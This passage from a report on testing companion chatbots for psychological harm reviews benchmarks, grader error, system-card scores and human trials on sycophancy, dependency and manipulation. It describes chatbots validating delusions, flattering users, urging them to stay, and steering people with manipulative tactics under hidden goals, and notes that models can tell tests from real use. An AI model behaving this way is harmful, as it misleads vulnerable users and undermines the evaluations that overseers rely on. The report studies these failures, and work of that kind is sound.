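GPT-5 did worst on addiction, where 71.6% of its replies helped. Many of those scenarios concern attachment to a chatbot, so its weakest area was the one closest to H2. It also handled early signs less well than open crises, with 76% of replies helping at the first stage and 93% at the fourth. That is a concern for H2 and H3 because users can change course most easily in the early weeks.

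The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the 51,693 harmful replies into 15 patterns in four groups:

| Group | Share of harmful replies | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating aggression | 22.5% | Treating aggression as normal; encouraging revenge |
| Minimising emotion | 35.1% | Playing down distress, mainly in suicide and depression; calling psychotic experiences coincidences |
| Misguided support | 29.8% | Light chat in place of help; encouraging risky acts; playing down distress in addiction; encouraging escapism; validation without guidance; romanticising attachment and loss; reinforcing paranoia; bare refusals in a crisis; treating thoughts of a final departure as normal |
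| Enabling eating disorders | 12.6% | Praising strict control of food; presenting fasting as healthy |

These patterns are probably more useful to a chatbot team than the scores, which come from models more than a year old. For example, when a simulated user couldn't sleep after an update removed a familiar AI voice, Gemma called the bond a "genuine connection" and promised to stay. The example chatbot could easily say the same to the widower.

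The scores also have weaknesses. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user gets worse whatever the chatbot replies. The study can't show that a good reply would have stopped the decline or that a bad one caused it. A simulated user may also behave differently from someone in distress. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, doubts that even people pretending to be patients behave like real patients.

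The grader received the scenario and its expected outcome but not the earlier conversation, so it couldn't detect that a chatbot was agreeing for the tenth time. Its ratings were also inconsistent, or at least hard to predict. It rated the reply "I can't help with that" as neutral in one violent crisis and as harmful in hundreds of other exchanges.

OpenAI's models wrote the test, took it and graded it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour GPT-5, but they take the consistently poor results of the other three models as a sign of real gaps. A biased grader would produce the same pattern, so only grading by clinicians could show which explanation is right.

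The example chatbot's team would need to write its own grading rules. One of the chatbot's controls for H3 is to offer ordinary explanations for the neighbours' flashing light. A grader that treats talk of coincidence as minimising distress might count that control as a failure. Clinicians could supply examples of ordinary explanations that help the user and ones that dismiss them.

### Replaying real conversations

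*DelusionEval* replays real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to chatbot use. The tested model receives the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A judge model checks that reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. The test then returns to the original transcript and moves on to the user's next message. It contains 589 conversation histories, each up to 20 messages long.

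Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Behaviours in the delusion category appeared in 15.6% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 50% of replies from its older GPT-4o. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1%, did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 56.0%. Among Anthropic's models, relationship behaviours such as romantic talk rose from 13.6% in the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% in the larger Opus 4.7. The researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these figures do not measure how often such replies occur in everyday use.

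Conversation length also affected the results. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A team that tests only short conversations could therefore underestimate its failure rate, even with realistic users.

The method is itself partly artificial, since the tested model starts from a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, and it might never have reached that point on its own. The test also leaves out memory across sessions, which is central to H3 in the example chatbot. The team would need to add stored notes to the replay and check whether the model later presents a suspicion as fact.

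### Risk factors in single replies

A team also has to decide what the grader should look for. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue against asking whether a reply is psychologically harmful. The answer depends on the user and on earlier conversations, which a grader can't see from the reply alone. The reply does show how the chatbot behaved, which the developer can change.

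They therefore look for eight behaviours with a plausible route to harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have something human: consciousness, a life history, a body or emotions. In the other four, it does one of the following:

- asks the user to stay or return to meet its own emotional needs
- presents itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them
- promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence
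- helps the user violate someone else's privacy

The researchers generated 47,062 replies and had language models label them. One human annotator then checked a targeted sample of 644 replies, making 2,959 yes-or-no judgements, and the models' labels agreed with 92.4% of these. The best detector works in two stages. A simple classifier that needs little computing power picks out suspicious replies, and a language model confirms or rejects them. On replies held back for testing, 86% of the detector's flags were correct (its precision), and it found 76% of the behaviours the annotator had found (its recall). Both figures are averages across the eight behaviours, and all the detectors were relatively weak at spotting claims of emotion.

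The detector's accuracy may vary with the kind of conversation. Its precision was about 76% on a sample of real chats with Replika, a companion chatbot. Role play is a particular problem, because a line such as "takes your hand" might be a claim to have a body or just part of a story. A single annotator's labels are also a weak standard, because nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed.

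Akpinar and colleagues mainly want to use their detector to monitor products after release, but a team can also run it on test conversations. For H2, the most relevant behaviours are asking the user to stay and offering to replace human company. H3 is harder to detect, because a chatbot can call the neighbours' signals deliberate without promising to agree with anything. None of the eight behaviours covers H1, so the team could test covert steering with simulated shoppers. It would choose purchases for which it already knows the cheapest option and count how often the chatbot leaves that option out.

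The behaviours tend to cluster. In the *DelusionEval* transcripts, after a reply that encouraged attachment, the next one did so about seven times as often as the overall rate would predict. A run of such replies is therefore a more useful signal than a single one. But Akpinar and colleagues haven't shown that these runs predict harm to users, and they call for studies that link the two. Until someone establishes that link, a low count supports G3 but doesn't show that users are safe.

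### What the grader misses

A recall of 0.76 can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the example chatbot's team repairs the memory behind H3 and tests 10,000 simulated sessions in which a user raises a private suspicion. The grader flags eight sessions, and a clinician confirms that the chatbot affirmed the suspicion in all of them. The team claims a rate of 0.8 per 1,000, just below its limit of 1 per 1,000. If the grader catches only 76% of failures, however, the best estimate is

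8 ÷ 0.76 = 10.5 failures, or 1.05 per 1,000

which is above the limit.

The clinician's check removes false alarms but doesn't find failures the grader missed. There may be two or three of those among the 9,992 sessions the grader passed, so reading 500 of these sessions at random would probably turn up none. Planting known failures works better. If clinicians write 100 sessions that each contain a failure and the grader catches 76, its true recall is probably between 67% and 83%, which puts the corrected failure rate between about 0.96 and 1.2 per 1,000 sessions. This range is too low if the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones.

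Chance adds further uncertainty, because another 10,000 sessions might contain five failures or twelve. If a perfect grader found no failures in about 3,000 sessions, the team could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per 1,000. With a grader whose recall is 0.76, the team would need about 3,000 ÷ 0.76 = 3,950 sessions without a flag to make the same claim. In both cases, the claim covers only conversations like the simulated ones.

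These tests assume that experts agree on what counts as a failure. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. The judge in *DelusionEval* matched human labels 77.9% of the time. A team should therefore publish its graders' error rates and how often its clinicians agreed alongside the failure rate, and correct that rate for grader error before comparing it with the limit.

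### Scores from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI first reported scores for emotional reliance in October 2025, when an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies from 0.507 to 0.976. This change within two months shows that targeted training can greatly alter this behaviour, at least on the test.

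OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, reports tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the model says and tries to provoke a bad reply. Each score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

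OpenAI ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, which is the one most people use, and without the product's extra safeguards. It based the tests on cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. In an earlier system card, for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its offline tests as close to a "worst case". Those tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models.

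The violation rate for emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, but OpenAI found that only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. A test that can't distinguish a threefold increase from chance is too small to support a limit such as 1 in 1,000. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model online, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

A per-message score can also make a chatbot look more reliable than it is over a whole conversation. At a score of 0.961, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation comply is 0.961²⁰, or about 45%, if failures are independent. More than half of these deliberately difficult conversations would then contain a violation. The real share is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster, but a reader can't work it out from the published average. The example chatbot's team should report both the per-message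 score and the share of conversations that contain a violation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. The model's protections for teenagers were on during these tests. The result provides little evidence about the widower, although OpenAI states that the model shouldn't encourage dependency in users of any age.

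Anthropic's cards place more weight on sycophancy. The company reported that it was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that replies that were too discouraging or moralising became slightly more common. The example team listed this side effect for H3, where a user feels disbelieved. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic described its work on user wellbeing under one heading for suicide and self-harm and another for sycophancy. A developer that copied this division would need to add dependency.

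On user wellbeing more broadly, results vary between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on broader safety tests, which include wellbeing, though the two performed about equally in longer conversations. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had done less well in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model on claude.ai. A company that builds its own chatbot on the same model wouldn't automatically get that correction, so it has to test its own product rather than rely on the model card.

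Anthropic also uses an automated audit, Petri, which scores sycophancy and encouragement of delusions from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that the score combines a behaviour's frequency and severity. Such a score is useful for comparing models, but a safety case can't convert it into a failure rate. The report adds that expert testers found Opus 4.7 tended to give in when users pushed back, which is one of the unsafe actions the example team identified under H3.

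Models may also score well partly because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

### End points and the course of a conversation

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) object that most of these tests define failure by a reply at a fixed end point, often after one turn or a few. Psychiatrists among them describe users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. The tests can therefore miss when the chatbot first validated a belief, whether it challenged the belief later, and how the user's certainty grew in between.

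Under one proposal, evaluators would test the whole dialogue and report what happens at each turn. For example, they could measure how many turns pass before the first warning sign, or whether the chatbot keeps offering help after the user ignores it. They would still use short tests, but would check them against much longer conversations.

Several multi-turn tests already do part of this. Besides those above, Morrin and colleagues discuss Psychosis-bench, which Au Yeung helped create, and SIM-VAIL, which simulates users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis or insecure attachment.

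| Test | Does the user react to the chatbot? | Length | What the grader scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis-bench | No | 12 turns | Confirmation of delusions, help with harm, and safety advice at each turn |
| SIM-VAIL | Yes | Up to 10 turns | Risk at each turn and across the conversation |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | No | About 18 turns on average | Each reply, without the earlier conversation |
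| *DelusionEval* | No | Up to 20 messages, with hundreds more in separate runs | Each reply, with the earlier conversation |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | Extended conversations | Each reply, averaged into one score |

These tests largely address the complaint about grading only the last reply. Turn-by-turn results can also show changes during a conversation that an average hides. Morrin and colleagues cite a 40-turn test from October 2025 in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A team can publish turn-by-turn results with almost no extra work, because it has already graded the replies.

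The length of the tests remains a problem. If the widower sends 30 messages a night, he will send about 5,400 in six months. The example team's simulated relationships last 30 sessions, which covers roughly the first month. The team could extend a few of them to 180 sessions and check whether the failure rate keeps rising after the thirtieth. If it does, the team can't use the shorter test to support a claim about six months of use.

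The other half of the objection is that a transcript doesn't reveal a person's state of mind, and adding more turns doesn't fix this. Two users may write similar sentences while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Morrin and colleagues therefore propose asking participants, after each short conversation, how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They also propose tracking how people sleep that night, what they do afterwards, and whether those who needed support accepted it. For H3, the first two questions matter most because they come closest to measuring the harm.

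## Evidence from studies of people

Tests on the model can support claims about the chatbot's own replies, such as the H1 limit on covert steering. Claims about what happens to users need evidence from people, and each hazard calls for a different study:

| Hazard | Claim that needs participants | What a good study would do |
|---|---|---|
| H1: covert steering | Users seldom make worse decisions because of the chatbot | Give shoppers real money, assign them at random to the chatbot or a plain list of options, and compare how much they overpay |
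| H2: reliance that displaces people | Isolated users keep up their contact with others | Offer the chatbot to a random half of a group of isolated people, and track everyone's social contact for at least six months, including those who stop using it |
| H3: affirming a false belief | Users don't become surer of unfounded beliefs | Assign people at random to agreeable or franker replies, and measure their certainty before, straight after and some weeks later |

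Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to a chatbot every night differ from people who don't, and may already have been losing touch with friends. If researchers assign the chatbot at random, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is much more likely to come from the chatbot.

### Nine experiments on manipulation

The most detailed evidence on H1 comes from Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and included 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

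Each participant gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave a view again. In the policy experiments, they considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements. Chance put each person in one of three groups:

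- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- **Control:** participants read static cards that favoured one side, and didn't talk to a model.

Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or donating, investing or spending part of a small bonus.

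The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In finance, for example, 327 of 502 people who initially opposed the model's goal switched sides under explicit steering, compared with 153 of 435 who read cards. The odds are 327 to 175 and 153 to 282, so the odds ratio is 3.44. In each cell below, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

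| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view much more strongly | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | 1.04†, 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, 0.79† |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34, 1.25 | 1.20†, 1.16† | 1.07†, 1.05† |
| Donated, invested or spent part of a bonus | 1.25†, 1.25† | 1.52, 1.38 | 1.16†, 1.02† |

The model changed beliefs more than behaviour. Even in finance, where it had the most influence, 62% of people under explicit steering invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. It had the least influence in health, where people under non-explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their views than people who read cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

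Because the cards also argued for one side, the ratios measure only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not the total effect of one-sided influence. Part of the effect may also be honest persuasion. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a team can't assume that a result from one country holds in another.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

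Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two groups of participants didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. How often the model tried to manipulate people (propensity) didn't consistently predict how much they changed (efficacy).

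People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it contained attacks on another group or doubts about other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may, for instance, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The results were also not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the language model that counted the tactics matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples.

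This weakens a safety case built on model tests alone. Suppose retraining reduces manipulative tactics in the example chatbot's shopping advice from 9% of replies to 3%. That is good evidence of less process harm, but it doesn't show that two thirds fewer users make bad purchases, because the tactics that remain may be the ones that work. One-sided facts can also persuade people without any of the listed tactics. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which factual detail made a model more persuasive than personalisation or size did. A developer with only transcripts should therefore limit its claim to the chatbot's behaviour and leave the claim about users' decisions undeveloped.

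The team could run similar experiments itself. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google was releasing all the materials needed to repeat its experiments, but cautioned that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The team would need to test the example chatbot as released, without extra instructions, because any bias in it comes from its training, whereas Google's researchers gave their model a hidden goal.

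### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Studying dependency takes longer than studying a single decision. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people in the US to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

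*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported in its March 2025 version that people who used a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But the voices also led people to spend more time with it, and adjusting for something that the treatment itself changes can create misleading differences. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

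People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. In the March version, each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence on a five-point scale and 0.05 points less contact with other people on a scale from 0 to 5. These differences are small. They also don't show that heavy use caused harm, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and lonelier people may have talked to it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

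Drop-out is another serious weakness. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) reached the final analysis. For example, the researchers excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row. The results could therefore leave out both someone who stopped because the conversations upset them and someone who lost interest, and these two cases would have opposite implications for H2.

### Four weeks with warmer and colder chatbots

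The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a larger trial with far less drop-out. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that makes the model seek a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

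A total of 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Chance decided which version they got, whether they discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who began, 1,820 (91%) finished, and losses were similar across the groups. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones:

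| Measure | Difference with warm versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health | No difference (95% range: −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations better (−0.02 to 0.10) |

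Warmth made people more attached but didn't measurably help or harm their health. The last row is mildly reassuring for H2, since it suggests warmth is unlikely to have damaged the average participant's social life within a month. But the comparison is with a colder chatbot, not with no chatbot, and the average participant spent far less time using a chatbot than the widower does.

Other results suggest how dependency might begin. At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead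 of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discusses emotional matters.

Applying the first figure to 10 million users would give a misleading estimate of about 435,000 people. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis, and few developers would release a chatbot as cold as the ones in the comparison.

Two findings should make the example team reconsider its hazard log. The log lists a good memory as a cause of H2, but memory had almost no effect on attachment in the trial, even though participants clearly noticed it. Either memory matters less than the team thinks or its effects take longer than four weeks to appear. The second finding is that attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, because the warmest one put some people off. Toning down a chatbot that users find cloying might therefore make them more attached to it.

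### Longer studies and better comparisons

A trial's result depends on what the comparison group does. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Thomas's *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* reports a two-week trial in which messaging a fellow student every day reduced loneliness by about 9%. Talking to a chatbot reduced it by about 2%, the same as writing one sentence a day in a journal. For H2, the fellow student is the more relevant comparison, because the chatbot may replace human contact.

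Few trials last longer than four weeks. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial, but it was designed to test whether a wellbeing app helps US students, not whether they come to depend on it.

Observational studies last longer. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, which may then have made them lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. Following people over time helps show which change came first, but another event, such as a divorce, can still cause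 both loneliness and chatbot use.

The example team's study of H2 lasts six months, longer than any of these trials. However, its users chose the chatbot, and the team matched them with similar people who hadn't. Matching can't account for differences that nobody measured, such as how much each person wanted company. Offering the chatbot to a random half of the volunteers would give stronger evidence. Some of the other half would use a rival product, so the team should record that and compare the groups as originally assigned.

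Drop-out could also overturn the result. The team found that contact halved for 5% of users and 4.5% of non-users, well within the limit of a two-point difference. But suppose 400 of the 2,000 users had left early, and the 5% was 80 of the 1,600 who stayed. If contact had also halved for 15% of those who left, or 60 people, the true figure would be 140 of 2,000, or 7%. The difference from non-users would then be 2.5 points, which exceeds the limit. The team should pay volunteers to answer the final questions even if they have stopped using the chatbot.

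### Sycophancy and belief

Experiments relevant to H3 study how agreement affects ordinary judgements, not delusions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict between people, then saw a reply that either took the user's side or matched what most people thought. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. Sycophancy changed how people saw the dispute and made them less inclined to repair the relationship. Because participants were randomly assigned to the different replies, this is good evidence that agreement can cause such changes, at least in people's immediate intentions.

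In a 2025 study cited by *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 decision problems and found that it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it was sycophantic. Experts had predicted that it would push them further apart. Participants probably discounted the flattery on average and still learned something from the advice.

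Both findings can be true. Sycophantic advice may be better than no advice but worse than frank advice. The average person may also discount flattery while a few people don't. H3 is a harder case than most decisions because the chatbot has only the user's account of his neighbours, so a reply that agrees with him flatters him without giving him useful advice.

An experiment for H3 needs a question with a known answer and a measure of confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a suitable design. In it, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule while a chatbot gave them feedback that confirmed or challenged their guesses, and the researchers could check whether people found the rule and how sure they were. The chatbot's team could repeat this over several sessions with memory switched on to see whether people treat their own earlier guesses as new evidence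 when the chatbot repeats them. This would test the mechanism behind H3, but it wouldn't show how often the mechanism leads to a breakdown, because a wrong guess about a puzzle carries no fear or shame.

### What clinical cases can show about cause

A clinical case series is a detailed account of several patients with a similar problem. It can include people whom no trial would recruit and reveal events nobody thought to measure. A clinician who has examined a patient can usually establish more about the case than someone relying on published reports, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did for their 18 cases.

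To judge whether a chatbot contributed to one person's illness, investigators need details that drug safety specialists also look for: whether heavy use began before the symptoms, whether the person improved after stopping and got worse after going back, whether the belief appears in the transcripts before the chatbot mentioned it, and whether sleep loss, drugs or a change of medication could explain the episode. If a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are signalling, improves during two weeks without the chatbot, and relapses within days of returning to it, that is stronger evidence than a frightening transcript alone. The evidence would be stronger still if the same thing happened twice, but no doctor should deliberately repeat the exposure.

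Even 50 convincing cases would not give a rate, but a case-control study can provide a comparison group. The team might work with hospitals to interview 300 people admitted with a first psychotic episode and 300 similar people admitted for other reasons. If 60 of the first group and 30 of the second had told a chatbot about a suspicion and had it agree, the odds ratio would be (60 ÷ 240) ÷ (30 ÷ 270) = 2.25.

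That figure would still need careful interpretation. Early psychosis can make someone talk about suspicions more, so the interviewers would have to establish what the person was doing before the first symptoms. People looking for a reason for their illness may also remember agreement that others forget, so transcripts would be better evidence than memory.

### How many people it takes to rule out a rare harm

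A study in which nobody came to serious harm may have been too small to detect a rare harm. If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n people are harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate of harm that the result leaves reasonably possible, which is about 3/n when p is small (the "rule of three").

Google DeepMind's researchers didn't set out to count severe psychological reactions. Suppose they had, and had found none among their 10,101 participants. The upper limit would be 3 ÷ 10,101, or about 3 in 10,000. Among the example chatbot's 10 million users, that would leave room for about 3,000 people. In fact, a third of the participants only read cards, so the limit for people who talked to the model would be higher. The same calculation for the dependency trials gives even weaker limits, again assuming that nobody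 came to severe harm:

| Participants | Number | Highest plausible rate | Equivalent among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments | 10,101 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Those who talked to the model | 6,812 | 4.4 in 10,000 | 4,400 |
| Those who finished Kirk and colleagues' trial | 1,820 | 16 in 10,000 | 16,500 |
| Those in Fang and colleagues' final analysis | 981 | 31 in 10,000 | 30,600 |

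These limits apply only to people like the participants and to the same amount of use. Akbulut and colleagues' participants had one short conversation each. If every conversation carried a separate risk of 3 in 10,000, about 3% of people would be harmed within 100 conversations.

The H3 limit is 20 severe episodes a year, or 1 in 500,000 users. To support this limit by the rule of three, the team would have to follow 1.5 million users for a year and find no episodes. It would be better to study the 20,000 users who are prone to suspicions, because the limit for them is 1 in 1,000, and following 3,000 of them for a year without an episode would be enough.

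But people prone to delusions sometimes have severe episodes whether or not they use a chatbot, so the count will almost never be zero. Suppose one in ten has an episode in a year. The team would need to detect a rise from 10% to 10.1%. By the usual standards for planning a trial, that would take about 1.4 million people in each of two groups. That is 70 times the number of such users in each group, so no trial of the chatbot could confirm that it stays within this limit.

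The developer can still estimate the risk in steps. If each of the 20,000 users raises a suspicion in 50 sessions a year, there are a million such sessions. Under the team's other limit for H3, the chatbot may affirm the suspicion in 1,000 of them. The total stays at or below 20 episodes only if at most 1 in 50 of those affirmations leads to an episode. Clinicians can debate whether that is realistic, and case-control studies can test it roughly. The safety case should present the result as an estimate and name its weakest step.

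### Ethical limits and defensible substitutes

To avoid causing real harm, Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and small bonuses, then showed participants a video explaining the deception and tested whether they had understood it. They tried more adversarial instructions only on simulated participants. The sycophancy experiments used relatively minor conflicts to limit distress. King writes that Google is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically where people may be more susceptible, such as in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

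These precautions are right, but they make the evidence look more reassuring than it should. Researchers mostly study mild situations, for a few weeks at most, with volunteers well enough to complete online surveys. Both four-week trials included only adults, but the example chatbot's scope statement covers users aged 13 and over. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the general population and that vulnerable users may be harmed more seriously. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes Stanford research on Character.AI, which indicated that AI companions may reinforce loneliness in some people, including those with limited social networks.

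A team can narrow these gaps without creating new danger, for example by testing the removal of a hazard. The developer could give a random half of its consenting users a safer version of the chatbot's memory feature a month before the rest, so that nobody gets a worse chatbot than they already had. This is defensible only while the team is unsure whether the change helps. Once it has good evidence that the old version harms people, it should release the new one to everyone and end the comparison.

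Researchers could also study a milder version of the harm. Volunteers without a history of psychosis could discuss a small worry with the chatbot, such as whether a colleague ignored an email on purpose, and report how certain they are before and after. The researchers would check on them a week later and correct any belief that the chatbot had strengthened. If their certainty rises, the team has good reason to fix the chatbot. If it doesn't, the team has learned less, because a person with a delusion may respond quite differently.

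The best available way to study the people most at risk is probably to follow those who already use chatbots. A psychiatric clinic could invite patients who are currently stable to share their transcripts, have a short weekly call with a nurse, and name a relative whom the nurse may contact. The team would agree in advance on signs for withdrawing a patient from the study, such as lost sleep or a plan to confront someone, and an independent clinician would decide when they apply. The nurse's calls would protect the patients, so the study would probably underestimate the harm to people who use chatbots without such support. A study that included teenagers would also need parental consent where the law requires it, and a way for them to raise concerns in private.

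## Monitoring after release

No trial can confirm that the example chatbot keeps H3 (affirming a false belief) within its limit of 20 severe episodes a year, because the trial would need more vulnerable users than the product has. A cautious launch provides little more evidence. If the developer gives a new version to 100,000 people for a month, a chatbot exactly at the limit will cause about 0.02 episodes, compared with one or two a month when all 10 million people use it. H2 (reliance that displaces people) is common enough to study before release, but it develops over months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time a study ends. A safety case for either hazard therefore has to rely partly on data from ordinary use.

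The developer has to prepare for monitoring before launch. It needs baseline measurements, because nobody can reconstruct them once everyone has the new version. It also needs volunteers to follow, a way for people to report harm, and a tested way to restore the previous version. The safety argument can then include a goal such as "the team notices a breach of a limit within a month and acts on it within a week". To support this goal, someone outside the team could run a drill by adding fictional cases to the monitoring data and timing the response.

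### OpenAI's weekly rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The last column applies those rates to the example chatbot:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Among 10 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 15,000 |
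| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 15,000 |

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and looked for matches in real traffic. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. In the second row, the figure for messages includes both explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the figure for users includes only explicit ones.

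The number of people affected over a year depends on how many of them are the same from week to week. If the same 7,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total is 7,000, but if they are different people each week, it is 364,000. The developer needs to know which is closer to the truth, because a small group with a lasting illness needs different help from a large group in passing crises.

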